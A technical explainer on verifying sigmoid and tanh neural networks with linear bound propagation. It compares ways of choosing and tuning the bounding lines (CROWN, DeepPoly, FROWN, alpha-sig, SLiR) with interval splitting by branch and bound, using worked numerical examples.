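# Verifying sigmoid and tanh networks: optimizing the bounding lines versus splitting the intervals

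## How straight-line bounds verify a network with curved activations

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A verifier computes a guarantee for a whole region of inputs at once, whereas testing tries inputs one at a time, and even a small region around a single image contains far too many to try. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, drew thirteen tools this year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that range from aircraft collision avoidance to power-grid planning.

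Most of the benchmark networks use ReLU as their activation function, the nonlinear step that a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, whereas sigmoid and tanh are curved. The competition's overview lists sigmoid for only four of 25 benchmarks, but LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, also use both functions. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) verifies LSTMs as well as plain sigmoid and tanh networks. Straight lines are easy to compute with but never fit a curve exactly, so a verifier for these networks has to keep the error small enough to complete the proof.

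### The property to prove

A verifier takes a property of the form h(x) > 0 for every input x in a set C. Here h is the network followed by whatever arithmetic expresses the requirement. The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier. Take an image x0 that the network correctly assigns to class y, and let every pixel change by up to ε. The changed images fill a box around x0. The network gives each class i a score f_i(x) and answers with the highest, so the quantity to watch is the worst margin between the correct class and any other:

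h(x) = min over i ≠ y of [ f_y(x) − f_i(x) ]

If h stays positive over the whole box, no change of that size can alter the answer. A verifier can bound the margin against each rival class separately. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, recommend bounding the difference f_y − f_i directly, by subtracting one row of the last layer's weights from another. Bounding the two scores separately can give a looser result, because each bound may assume a different worst-case image and there may be no single image that produces both.

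Finding the exact minimum of h is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, and exact methods slow down quickly as networks grow. Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sorts verifiers into exact ones, which run in exponential time, and relaxed ones, which are efficient but incomplete, meaning that they sometimes fail to prove a true property. The method below is a relaxed one.

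### Sigmoid and tanh

The two functions are

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid σ(x) rises from 0 to 1, and tanh(x) rises from −1 to 1. Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, so any method for bounding one carries over to the other. Both are convex for x < 0 and concave for x > 0, with a single inflection point at 0, where they are steepest. We call such functions S-shaped activations.

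Where the curve is convex, every tangent lies below it and the chord between any two of its points lies above it. Where the curve is concave, the reverse is true. Over an interval that straddles 0, the curve is convex on one side and concave on the other, so finding a line that stays above or below it takes more care.

### Bound propagation on one hidden layer

Zhang and colleagues gave their method the name CROWN, and most of the verifiers discussed here descend from it. It needs one thing from each neuron: an interval [l, u] that is certain to contain the neuron's input, whichever x from the box enters the network. This is the pre-activation interval. Over that interval the method encloses the activation between two bounding lines,

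s_L·z + t_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ s_U·z + t_U for all z in [l, u].

The lines may cross the curve outside [l, u], but the bounds still hold because z always lies within that interval. Replacing the activation with the region between the lines is called a relaxation.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, so that h(x) is a weighted sum of terms w_j·σ(z_j) plus a constant, and each z_j is a linear function of x. The aim is a lower bound on h. Where w_j is positive, the verifier replaces σ(z_j) by its lower line. Where w_j is negative, it uses the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns the inequality round: the larger σ(z_j) is, the smaller the term. What remains is linear in the z_j. Substituting their formulas in terms of x and collecting coefficients gives

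h(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in the box.

The smallest value of a linear function over a box needs no solver. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, at a cost of ε times the size of its coefficient, so the minimum is

A·x0 − ε‖A‖₁ + c,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. This number is the verified bound. If it is above zero, the property holds. The whole procedure, from lines to final number, is bound propagation.

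A small case shows the arithmetic. Let two inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], so that x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1, and let

z1 = 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, z2 = 1 + (x1 − x2)/2, h = σ(z1) − σ(z2) + 0.235.

Both pre-activation intervals are [0, 2], where sigmoid is concave. The first term has a positive coefficient and takes a lower line, the chord 0.5 + 0.1904·z1. The second has a negative coefficient and takes an upper line. The tangent at the midpoint, z2 = 1, leaves the least area between line and curve, and its equation is 0.5345 + 0.1966·z2. Substitution gives

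h(x) ≥ −0.0031·x1 + 0.1935·x2 + 0.1943,

and the minimum over the box is 0.1943 − 0.1966 = −0.0023. The proof fails, narrowly. Yet the property is true: the real minimum of h is about 0.0039, at the corner (−1, −1). Both lines touch the curve there. The linear bound, however, has its minimum at the corner (1, −1), where z1 = 1 and z2 = 2 and both lines have drifted away from the curve.

### Where the intervals come from, and why depth hurts

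With more hidden layers, the verifier repeats the substitution one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. Each substitution gives new coefficients on the previous layer's activations, and the signs of those coefficients determine whether the verifier uses each neuron's upper or lower line. But each line depends on a pre-activation interval, and the steps described so far don't give the intervals for the later layers.

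Bound propagation also supplies the intervals [l, u]. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's input is a linear function of x, so its range over the box can be computed exactly. For a neuron in the second layer, the verifier treats the neuron's input as the output of a smaller network and runs bound propagation twice, once for l and once for u. It then repeats this for each later layer. Because each layer needs its own backward passes through all the earlier ones, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers, as Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. This is still little computation compared with exact methods. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

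Plain interval arithmetic takes less computation. It pushes ranges forward layer by layer and ignores how neurons depend on one another. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that starts from such intervals and tightens them with CROWN passes. Users can skip the tightening to save time, but the bounds are then looser.

Looseness in an early layer loosens the final bounds in two ways. The gap between a line and its curve is multiplied by the weights that follow and added to the final sum. It also widens the intervals of later neurons, which forces their lines further from the curve. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the first effect for ReLU networks, where the errors of individual neurons accumulate during the backward pass until the bounds are very loose.

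The error usually grows with depth, but not always. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analysed ReLU networks with d neurons in every layer and every weight equal to 1/d^p. When p > 1, the weights into each neuron sum to less than one and the error shrinks toward zero as layers are added; when p < 1, they sum to more than one and the error grows without bound. The analysis assumes ReLU and a restricted kind of relaxation, so it gives no rates for sigmoid or tanh, but weights can also magnify or shrink the error in those networks.

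### When the bound fails

A verified bound below zero does not establish whether the property is true, because the true minimum lies above the bound and may be positive, as in the example, or negative. To show that a property is false, a verifier has to find a counterexample, an input with h(x) ≤ 0, and it usually searches for one with a separate method.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in the 2026 competition, goes no further than this. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and a version of CROWN with tuned lines, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are still too loose to prove the property. It placed ninth. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same kind of bounds and adds a search that divides the problem. Ladner and colleagues present SuperSimple as a measure of how far simple methods get, though the ranking is not a controlled comparison, because SuperSimple ran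 without a GPU and the winner used several other techniques.

The first remedy for a failed bound is to choose other lines. CROWN uses static lines, which a rule fixes from l and u alone, although many other lines are usually just as valid. In the example, moving the tangent point from 1 to 1.07 raises the verified bound from −0.0023 to 0.0037 and proves the property. The new line encloses slightly more area than the old one, which agrees with Kern and colleagues' warning that the lines that fit each neuron best need not give the best bound on the output. The choice of lines also matters on real networks. DeepPoly propagates bounds as CROWN does but places its sigmoid and tanh lines by a different rule. Shi and colleagues list results for both on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On a six-layer tanh network with 100 neurons per layer, DeepPoly verified 38 images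 and CROWN 18. On a nine-layer network of the same width, DeepPoly verified 18 and CROWN 44. Neither static rule is better on both networks, which is a good reason to let a verifier tune its lines to the property it is checking.

The other remedy is to split an interval. The verifier picks a neuron and a point p inside its pre-activation interval, and treats [l, p] and [p, u] as separate problems. Every input in the box falls into one part or the other, so a positive bound on each proves the property for all of them. The lines can follow the curve more closely over the shorter intervals. In the example, splitting the interval of z1 at 1 and keeping the midpoint tangent for z2 gives verified bounds of 0.0039 and 0.0384, which are both positive and so prove the property.

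One split is rarely enough on a real network, so verifiers use branch and bound. In the version of Shi and colleagues, the verifier first tries bound propagation on the whole problem and stops if that succeeds. Otherwise it keeps a pool of open subproblems. It repeatedly takes one out, splits it, computes a bound for each part, discards the parts with a positive bound and returns the rest to the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty. If time runs out first, the answer is again "unknown". A GPU can handle many subproblems at once, but each split turns one problem into two, so the pool can grow much faster than the verifier clears it.

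### Why ReLU is easier to split

Branch and bound for neural networks was developed around ReLU, and it suits ReLU unusually well. ReLU is max(0, z), which is flat to the left of 0 and equal to z to the right. A neuron whose interval lies entirely on one side of 0 is already linear and needs no relaxation. If the interval straddles 0, a single split at 0 makes the neuron exactly linear in both parts. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes such a split as eliminating that neuron's relaxation error. The split point is always 0, and there is no reason to split the same neuron twice. With N straddling neurons there are at most 2^N combinations of sides, which is finite but can be very large, and the whole network is linear in each.

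Unlike ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are still curved on each side of a split at 0. The split separates the convex part from the concave part, which makes valid lines easier to find. Further splits can make the gap between line and curve as small as desired, but no finite number of them brings it to zero. The verifier also has to choose the split point, not just the neuron, because 0 is not always the best point and some intervals, such as [0, 2], do not contain it in their interior. Each part of a split sigmoid neuron then needs a new pair of lines, whereas a split ReLU neuron has no lines left to tune.

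## Which lines are valid for sigmoid and tanh, and what is left to choose

The lines that a sigmoid or tanh neuron can use depend on where its pre-activation interval [l, u] lies relative to the inflection point at 0. Zhang and colleagues sort neurons into three groups by the signs of l and u, and later work has largely kept that division. Below, σ stands for either function unless a formula belongs to only one of them, σ' is the slope of the curve, and

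T_d(z) = σ(d) + σ'(d)(z − d)

is the tangent to the curve at the point d.

### Intervals on one side of zero

If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex over the whole interval, so chords lie above it and tangents below. The best upper line is the chord through the end points (l, σ(l)) and (u, σ(u)), because any other valid upper line must pass on or above both points and so cannot go below the chord between them. The verifier only has to choose the lower line, which can be the tangent at any d in [l, u]. Two such tangents cross between their tangent points, and each is closer to the curve on its own side of the crossing, so neither is better over the whole interval.

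If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave, so the lower line is the chord and the upper line may be tangent at any point in [l, u]. That is why only the line for z2 could be tuned in the earlier example.

### Intervals that straddle zero

Now let l < 0 < u. A lower tangent must touch the curve at some d < 0, in the convex part, because a tangent at a positive point lies above the curve nearby. The tangent T_d at such a point stays below the convex part. On [0, u], the difference σ(z) − T_d(z) is concave, so its minimum is at an endpoint. The difference is positive at 0, so the line is valid exactly when T_d(u) ≤ σ(u).

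Sliding d to the right raises T_d(u). For d far to the left the tangent is almost flat and passes below (u, σ(u)), and for d = 0 it passes above. In between there is exactly one point where it hits the end of the curve, the solution of

σ(u) = σ(d) + σ'(d)(u − d), with d < 0.

The lower line may be tangent anywhere from l to this point, which we call d_L. Tangents at points left of l are also valid, but the tangent at l lies above them over the whole interval, so they are never worth using.

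The equation has no closed-form solution, and Zhang and colleagues solve it by binary search. For sigmoid with u = 2, d_L ≈ −0.917, so on the interval [−3, 2] the lower line can touch the curve anywhere between −3 and −0.917.

The upper line follows the mirror image of this argument. Its tangent point has to be positive, and the line must not cut below the left end of the curve. The limit d_U solves

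σ(l) = σ(d) − σ'(d)(d − l), with d > 0,

and the valid range runs from d_U to u. For l = −3 it starts at d_U ≈ 1.264. Because both functions are symmetric about their inflection point, the upper limit for a left end l is minus the lower limit for a right end −l, so one solver or lookup table serves both lines.

The range can be empty, as on [−0.5, 2], where the left end lies to the right of d_L = −0.917 and every lower tangent inside the interval exceeds σ(u) at u. The lower line is then the chord, which is valid because the curve is steeper than the chord at l, rises above it and does not meet it again until u. The chord is also the only sensible choice, since every valid lower line passes on or below both end points and so is never above the chord between them. A verifier can detect this case by checking whether the tangent at l exceeds σ(u) at u, which does not require solving an equation.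 The upper line becomes a chord in the mirrored case, when the tangent at u passes below (l, σ(l)). *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) points out that the two lines cannot both be chords, because the curve would have to be straight.

Valid lines can be far from the curve even when there are many to choose from. On [−1, 1], the steepest valid lower and upper lines for sigmoid are less than 0.01 apart at z = 0. On [−10, 10], the range of tangent points is far longer, but the steepest lower line has a slope of only 0.074, and the gap between the steepest lower and upper lines at z = 0 is 0.48.

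### Static lines, and why the least area is not the best bound

A static rule picks one line from each range. For a straddling interval, Zhang and colleagues use the end of the range, d_L for the lower line and d_U for the upper, so each line touches the curve once and meets it again at the far end point. For intervals on one side of 0, they allow any tangent point. DeepPoly gives both lines of a straddling neuron the same slope, the smaller of σ'(l) and σ'(u), and runs the lower line through the left end point and the upper line through the right one. DeepPoly's lines are valid because σ' rises up to 0 and falls after it, so the curve is at least as steep as the lines throughout the interval.

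On [−3, 2], DeepPoly's lines both have slope 0.045, while CROWN's lower line has slope 0.204 and its upper line 0.172. CROWN's lower line is much closer to the curve near u, and DeepPoly's is closer near l. For the upper lines, CROWN's is closer near l and DeepPoly's is closer near u. So neither rule is tighter across the whole interval, which fits the mixed results of the two methods on the MNIST tanh networks.

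Another common rule minimizes the area between the two lines. The area under a straight line over [l, u] is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so the upper line with the least area is the valid one that is lowest at the midpoint. This is the tangent at the midpoint if that tangent is valid. Otherwise, it is the tangent at the nearest end of the valid range, or the chord if the range is empty. The lower line works the same way.

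This rule and CROWN's agree on [−3, 2] but not on [−0.5, 2]. On the second interval, the valid tangent points for the upper line start at about 0.25 and include the midpoint, 0.75. The area between the upper line and the curve is 0.045 with the tangent at 0.75 and 0.060 with the tangent at 0.25. Kern and colleagues show a larger difference on a tanh interval, where the starting lines of α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that tunes its lines, enclose an area of 7.48, although 4.54 is possible.

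Even the line with the least area does not guarantee the best verified bound. The area depends on the line's height at the midpoint. The final minimum lies at one corner of the input box, where each neuron has a particular input value, so the verified bound depends only on the height of each neuron's line at that value.

The example from the previous section shows this exactly. If the upper line for z2 is tangent at d, the verified bound works out as the smaller of two numbers:

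0.9254 − T_d(2) and 0.735 − T_d(1).

The first comes from the corner (1, −1), where z2 = 2, and the second from the corner (−1, −1), where z2 = 1. The tangent at the midpoint, d = 1, makes T_d(1) as small as possible, but the first corner decides the bound. Moving to d = 1.07, which completed the proof, adds about 1.5% to the area. It raises the line by only 0.0002 at z2 = 1 and lowers it by 0.0060 at z2 = 2. Beyond d = 1.07, the second corner decides the bound, and the bound falls again. The best tangent point is therefore where both corners give the same bound, and it depends on the weights and the property as well as on l and u.

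One option is to choose tangent points by the output bound alone. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, using only two settings for a whole network, a starting tangent point and a multiplier. For each neuron, the method begins at the starting point and multiplies it repeatedly until the line is valid. For each image, an automatic tuner tried 150 pairs of settings and kept the pair with the highest verified bound. On a sigmoid network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the resulting tangent points clustered much more closely around one value than CROWN's did. König and colleagues take this as a hint that there is a best region for tangent points, but the evidence is weak because starting every neuron at the same value would produce a cluster anyway.

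In deeper networks, a tighter line sometimes gives a looser output bound. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) observed this in *Fastened CROWN*, where one lower line is called tighter than another if it is valid and lies above the other everywhere inside [l, u]. They also proved that this cannot happen if the verifier uses the same lines for a neuron throughout, both when it computes the later intervals and when it computes the final bound. It can happen otherwise because bound propagation substitutes the lines without enforcing the intervals. If an interval was computed with other lines, the substituted formulas can give the neuron an input outside that interval, where the line that is tighter inside it may be the worse of the two.

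### The tangent point as the parameter

A bounding line has a slope and an intercept, but Lyu and colleagues showed that a verifier can tune the line and keep it valid by varying just one number. If the slopes stay the same, the coefficients in the backward substitution do too, and each intercept only adds to the final constant. Raising a lower line or lowering an upper line without changing its slope therefore never loosens the bound, so the best intercept for each slope is the one at which the line just touches the curve.

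Their method, FROWN, takes the tangent point d as the relaxation parameter:

slope = σ'(d), intercept = σ(d) − d·σ'(d).

If a gradient step moves d outside the range derived above, the verifier resets it to the nearest valid value. Where only the chord makes sense, there is no parameter to tune. α-CROWN also tunes the tangent points of S-shaped activations, an idea that Shi and colleagues credit to Lyu and colleagues.

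With this parameterization, the soundness of the proof depends on the limits d_L and d_U. If a numerical solver returns a d_L slightly too far to the right, the lower line rises above the curve near u and the proof may be wrong. An implementation should therefore round d_L to the left and d_U to the right.

Tangent points also respond unevenly to gradient steps. Increasing d changes the line's height at a point z at the rate σ''(d)(z − d), where σ'' is the rate of change of the curve's slope. In the curve's flat tails, σ'' is close to zero (−0.017 for sigmoid at d = 4), so a tangent point that starts there has to move a long way before the line changes much.

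### The slope as the parameter

Chevalier and colleagues tune the slope instead and compute the intercept from it. Their method, α-sig, needs a formula for the tangent point in terms of the slope α. For sigmoid,

σ'(d) = e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d))² = 1 / (e^d + 2 + e^(−d)) = 1 / (2 cosh d + 2).

Setting this equal to α gives

cosh d = 1/(2α) − 1.

For any slope strictly between 0 and 1/4, two points satisfy the equation, c and −c, with c = arcosh(1/(2α) − 1). An upper line has to touch the concave part and takes d = c, and a lower line takes d = −c. Since the intercept is σ(d) − αd, the two intercepts are

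upper: β = 1/(1 + e^(−c)) − αc,

lower: β = 1/(1 + e^c) + αc.

The upper and lower intercepts add up to 1 because the sigmoid is symmetric. At α = 0.105, for example, c is 2.00, the upper intercept is 0.671 and the lower one is 0.329.

Because the two formulas differ only in a sign, α-sig can put the current sign of a neuron's coefficient directly into the intercept formula at every step. This sign determines whether the neuron's lower or upper line is used, and it can flip as the slopes in later layers change.

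The valid slopes are simply the slopes at the valid tangent points:

| Interval | Lower line: tangent points | Lower line: slopes | Upper line: tangent points | Upper line: slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | l to u | σ'(l) to σ'(u) | chord | slope of the chord |
| l < 0 < u | l to d_L; chord if l > d_L | σ'(l) to σ'(d_L) | d_U to u; chord if u < d_U | σ'(u) to σ'(d_U) |
| l ≥ 0 | chord | slope of the chord | l to u | σ'(u) to σ'(l) |

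The steepest slopes for a straddling interval still require a numerical solution. Chevalier and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a quadratic approximation at the current guess, solve that exactly, and repeat. They use the chord as the upper line when the tangent at u is at or below the curve at l, that is, when σ(u) − σ'(u)(u − l) ≤ σ(l). The paper misprints this condition, with u and l in place of σ(u) and σ(l). The printed test would never select the chord, because it would require σ'(u) ≥ 1 and the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

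FROWN and α-sig search the same set of lines as long as the limits are correct, but a step in the parameter moves the line differently in each. When the slope increases and the intercept changes with it, the height of the line at z changes at the rate z − d. This rate no longer includes the factor σ''(d), so a step's effect no longer shrinks in the tails.

This overlap is hard to reconcile with the claim by Chevalier and colleagues that theirs was the first explicitly tunable, maximally tight linear relaxation for sigmoid. FROWN had tuned tangents to the sigmoid five years earlier, and the CROWN version that König and colleagues used as their baseline in 2024 already tuned its sigmoid lines, though not its tanh lines. The new part of α-sig is the explicit formula for computing a line's intercept from its slope.

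### Shifting a line of any slope

Both parameterizations so far depend on a case analysis worked out by hand for one kind of curve. Kern and colleagues avoid it in their method SLiR, short for "shifting-based linear relaxations". They take a line through the origin with any slope m and shift it upward until it clears the activation f over the whole interval. The intercept of the upper line is

b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of [ f(x) − m·x ],

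and the lower line uses the minimum instead. Every slope gives a valid line by construction.

The maximum is easy to find when the slope of f has a known inverse. It lies either at an end of the interval or at an interior point where f'(x) = m, so the verifier only has to evaluate f(x) − m·x at a few candidates. For sigmoid, σ' = σ(1 − σ), and solving σ(1 − σ) = m gives

s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), x = ln( s / (1 − s) ), for 0 < m ≤ 1/4.

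For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh², which gives

x = ± artanh √(1 − m), for 0 < m ≤ 1.

The paper's main text has arctan here, but its appendix has the correct inverse. For slopes outside these limits, the two end points are the only candidates.

For sigmoid on [−3, 2] with m = 0.15, the interior candidates are x = ±1.491. The values of σ(x) − 0.15x at −3, −1.491, 1.491 and 2 are 0.497, 0.407, 0.593 and 0.581. The largest, 0.593, is the intercept of the upper line, and the smallest, 0.407, is the intercept of the lower line. The calculation doesn't require checking which side of 0 the interval lies on or whether a chord is needed. It also shortens the code. Kern and colleagues report 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 in α-CROWN. For functions such as GELU, whose slope has no convenient inverse, SLiR shifts the line against a piecewise linear envelope of the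 function.

A valid line can still be loose. With m = 0.25 on the same interval, the largest value of sigmoid(z) − 0.25z is 0.797, at the left end. The upper line 0.25z + 0.797 touches the curve only there and reaches 1.297 at z = 2, although sigmoid never exceeds 1. The tangent at d_U touches the curve at the same end point but reaches only 0.906 at z = 2, so the steeper line is no tighter anywhere in the interval.

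Kern and colleagues rule out such slopes using the concave envelope, the lowest concave function that lies on or above f over [l, u]. For sigmoid on a straddling interval, the envelope runs straight from the left end point to the curve at d_U and then follows the curve to u. If only the chord is sensible, the envelope is the chord. Let a_max be the envelope's steepest slope. By their Lemma 1, for any valid upper line U with a slope greater than a_max, there is another valid upper line with slope a_max that lies strictly below U everywhere on [l, u] except possibly at l.

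The proof takes only a few lines for a continuous function. The envelope starts at the height f(l) and never rises faster than a_max, so the line

V(x) = f(l) + a_max·(x − l)

stays on or above it and is valid. The line U starts at f(l) or higher and rises faster than V. Hence U(x) is at least V(x) + ε(x − l), which is greater than V(x) for every x > l. A mirrored argument excludes slopes below the envelope's smallest slope, a_min. For lower lines the same holds with the convex envelope, the highest convex function on or below f.

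For sigmoid and tanh, the remaining slopes are exactly those in the table. Kern and colleagues conclude that the restriction does not compromise the quality of the available lines. That is true for each neuron over [l, u], but it does not fully settle whether the restriction affects the output bound. Lyu and colleagues impose a similar restriction on FROWN for simplicity and expect a wider search to give tighter bounds. They also observe that tighter lines can loosen the output bound, which explains how both groups can be right.

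SLiR finds a_min and a_max from the envelope of sampled points on the curve, and recomputes them whenever the intervals change. Sampling makes these limits slightly inexact, which can make the line somewhat looser but not invalid, because the verifier computes a new shift for whatever slope it uses. Under the other two parameterizations, an error in d_L can make the line invalid.

The last ingredient keeps gradient steps from overshooting. The range of useful slopes can be very narrow and differs from neuron to neuron. In one case that Kern and colleagues plot it runs from 0.0571 to 0.1248, so a step of 0.05 would cross about three quarters of it. They therefore tune an unrestricted number θ and squeeze it into the range with a sigmoid:

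m(θ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ).

To start from a given slope m, the verifier needs the inverse,

θ = ln( (m − a_min) / (a_max − m) ).

The paper's version has a_max − a_min in the denominator, so it does not invert the formula. The mapping is almost flat near both ends of the range, so a slope that starts there receives hardly any gradient. For many straddling intervals, the line with the least area lies exactly at an end.

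In practice the restriction and the mapping both help. When Kern and colleagues tuned raw slopes on a CIFAR-10 network at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, the bounds became sharply worse after the first step. Restricting the slopes made them worsen less, and adding the mapping made them improve consistently. Kern and colleagues also removed the restriction and the mapping in turn on MNIST networks with six different activation functions, none of them sigmoid or tanh. One of the six, LogLog, is the S-shaped function 1 − e^(−e^x), which is convex left of 0 and concave right of it. On that network SLiR verified 23 of 100 images with its starting lines and 32 after tuning. It verified only 25 with a wider slope range and only 24 when it tuned the slopes directly. On the other five networks, either change reduced the number of verified images by at most seven, and on the Swish network neither reduced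 it.

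## Choosing the lines by gradient ascent, and what it gains

Once every adjustable line has a relaxation parameter, the verified bound is a function of those parameters, and a verifier can raise it by gradient ascent. This works like training a neural network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and only the lines change. FROWN, α-CROWN, α-sig and SLiR all use this technique, but they differ in how they parameterize a line and in how much of the bound computation they tune.

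### The loop

Let θ stand for all the relaxation parameters together. For any θ, bound propagation yields coefficients A(θ) and a constant c(θ), and the verified bound is

B(θ) = A(θ)·x0 − ε‖A(θ)‖₁ + c(θ).

The formula already includes the minimum over all inputs in the box, so what remains is to maximize B over θ. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which does this for ReLU networks. The formula printed in that paper has a minimum over the parameters where it needs a maximum, and would select the loosest bound. LeCates and Wu print the correct version.

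The procedure has six steps:

1. Start each parameter at a static line. Luna, the tool that LeCates and Wu built, starts from CROWN's lines. SLiR first spends 100 gradient steps on reducing the area between each neuron's two lines.
2. Run bound propagation with the current lines and compute B(θ).
3. Compute the derivative of B(θ) with respect to every parameter.
4. Move each parameter a short way in the direction that raises B. Chevalier and colleagues suggest Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size to each parameter.
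5. If a parameter has left its valid range, move it back to the nearest end of the range. SLiR doesn't need this step, because its sigmoid mapping keeps every slope in range.
6. Keep the highest bound found so far. Stop if it is above zero or if the budget of steps has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Step 3 takes less computation than it might seem to. Bound propagation is a long chain of simple arithmetic, which libraries such as PyTorch can differentiate automatically. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the parameters at once and takes a few times as much computation as the bound propagation itself.

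In the small example from the first section, the upper line for z2 starts as the tangent at d = 1, which gives a verified bound of −0.0023. Raising d lowers the line at the deciding corner, (1, −1), at a rate of 0.091, and the bound rises at the same rate. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves d to 1.045 and the bound to 0.0018. The positive bound proves the property, so the loop can stop.

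If the verifier continues, the second step moves d to 1.089 and the bound to 0.0036. This value of d is past the best tangent point, 1.07, and the corner (−1, −1) now determines the bound. The derivative has changed sign and is less than a tenth of its former size, so the third step moves d back only to 1.085. The function has a sharp ridge where the two corners give the same bound, and gradient steps tend to jump across such ridges. The latest bound may be lower than an earlier one, so the verifier stores the best.

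### Why the loop can stop at any time

Every θ in the valid range gives lines that enclose the activations, and bound propagation with these lines gives a true lower bound on h, however badly they are chosen. Xu and colleagues make the same point about ReLU neurons, whose free slopes do not affect the correctness of the bounds. A verifier can therefore stop the optimization after one step or after 300, and can take the best bound from several runs with different starting lines.

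Only the lines and the propagation have to be correct, so the derivatives can be wrong without making the bound invalid. A wrong derivative leads to a worse choice of lines and therefore a looser bound. LeCates and Wu note that Luna and the other leading verifiers compute in floating-point arithmetic, so even with correct lines and propagation, their guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

### Why deep networks make the search harder

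With one hidden layer, B is a concave function of the slopes m_j, so any local maximum is global and gradient ascent with small enough steps cannot get stuck below the best bound. For a fixed input x, the lower bound on h(x) is a sum of terms w_j·(m_j·z_j + b_j), where b_j is the intercept that belongs to the slope m_j. The product m_j·z_j is linear in m_j. When w_j is positive, the term uses a lower line, and b_j is the minimum of σ(z) − m_j·z over the interval, which is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions. When w_j is negative, the term uses an upper line, and b_j is the maximum of the same expression, which is convex and becomes concave when multiplied by w_j. B is the minimum of these sums over all x, so it is concave too. Tuning tangent points instead of slopes describes the same lines with different parameters and adds no new local maxima.

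A second hidden layer removes this guarantee. Substituting the lines of both layers multiplies their slopes, so A(θ) contains products such as m₁·m₂. Such a product is neither convex nor concave, because it curves upward along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and downward along the path from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Changing the later slopes can also flip the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient, which switches that neuron from its lower line to its upper one. Lyu and colleagues prove that the problem is in general non-convex for networks with two or more hidden layers, which they describe as more than two layers because they count the output layer.

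It is less clear how often gradient ascent stops at a poor local maximum. Chevalier and colleagues report that their runs "smoothly converge to what appears to be a global maximum", but the curve could level off just as smoothly at a local one. LeCates and Wu have some evidence that local maxima matter. They ran two implementations of α-CROWN on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and the results agreed closely on most instances but diverged on two properties with small output bounds. They attribute this to the function being nearly flat there, so that tiny numerical differences lead the two programs to different local optima. Those networks use ReLU, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for sigmoid or tanh. With any of these activations, a poor local maximum loosens the bounds but leaves the proof valid.

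### Different lines for different targets

Verifying a deep network takes many runs of bound propagation, some to compute the neurons' intervals and others to bound the output. The original CROWN encloses a given neuron's activation between the same two lines in every run. Lyu and colleagues call this self-consistency, and their method, FROWN, drops it. Each run is a separate proof, and a line only has to be valid over its neuron's interval, so runs that bound different quantities can use different lines for the same activation.

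This freedom helps because the best line differs between targets. Suppose the neuron z2 of the example also feeds a neuron in a further layer, whose input is −σ(z2). That input is lowest at z2 = 2, so the best upper line for σ(z2) is the tangent at 2, which gives the exact lower bound, −0.881. The tangent at 1.07, which is best for h, gives only −0.921. Using the tangent at 2 for h would lower the verified bound on h from 0.0037 to −0.041, and the proof would fail.

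Similarly, the parameters that give the best lower bound on a target may not give the best upper bound, so Luna optimizes the two bounds in separate runs with separate parameters. This doubles the work, but LeCates and Wu say that sharing parameters often gives less precise bounds.

### Tuning the intervals as well

The loop needs the least computation when it computes all pre-activation intervals once, keeps them fixed, and tunes only the lines used for the final bound. α-sig works this way and takes the intervals as an input. Each step then requires one backward pass from the output to the input, plus computing the derivatives.

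A verifier can also tune the lines used to compute the intervals. Narrower intervals allow closer lines in later layers, so the gains can build up through the network. Xu and colleagues point out that, for ReLU, tuning with fixed intervals can at best match the bound that a linear-programming solver finds for the same relaxation, whereas tuning all the lines together can beat it.

Joint tuning takes far more computation, because every step has to recompute the intervals from the second hidden layer onward. In a network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons and nine margins to bound, tuning only the final lines carries 9 bounds back through 6 activation layers, or 54 substitutions per step. Joint tuning also needs 1,000 interval bounds for each recomputed layer, a lower and an upper one for each neuron. The bounds for the second hidden layer go back through one activation layer, those for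 the third through two, and so on up to five for the sixth, which adds 15,000 substitutions per step. With separate lines for every target, the number of lines grows in the same proportion, from 27,000 to about 7.5 million. The running time grows more slowly than these counts, because a GPU, or even a CPU, can process many bounds together.

For ReLU networks, Luna saves some of this work by not tightening intervals that lie entirely on one side of 0. For sigmoid and tanh, which have no linear pieces, this shortcut would leave the bounds looser.

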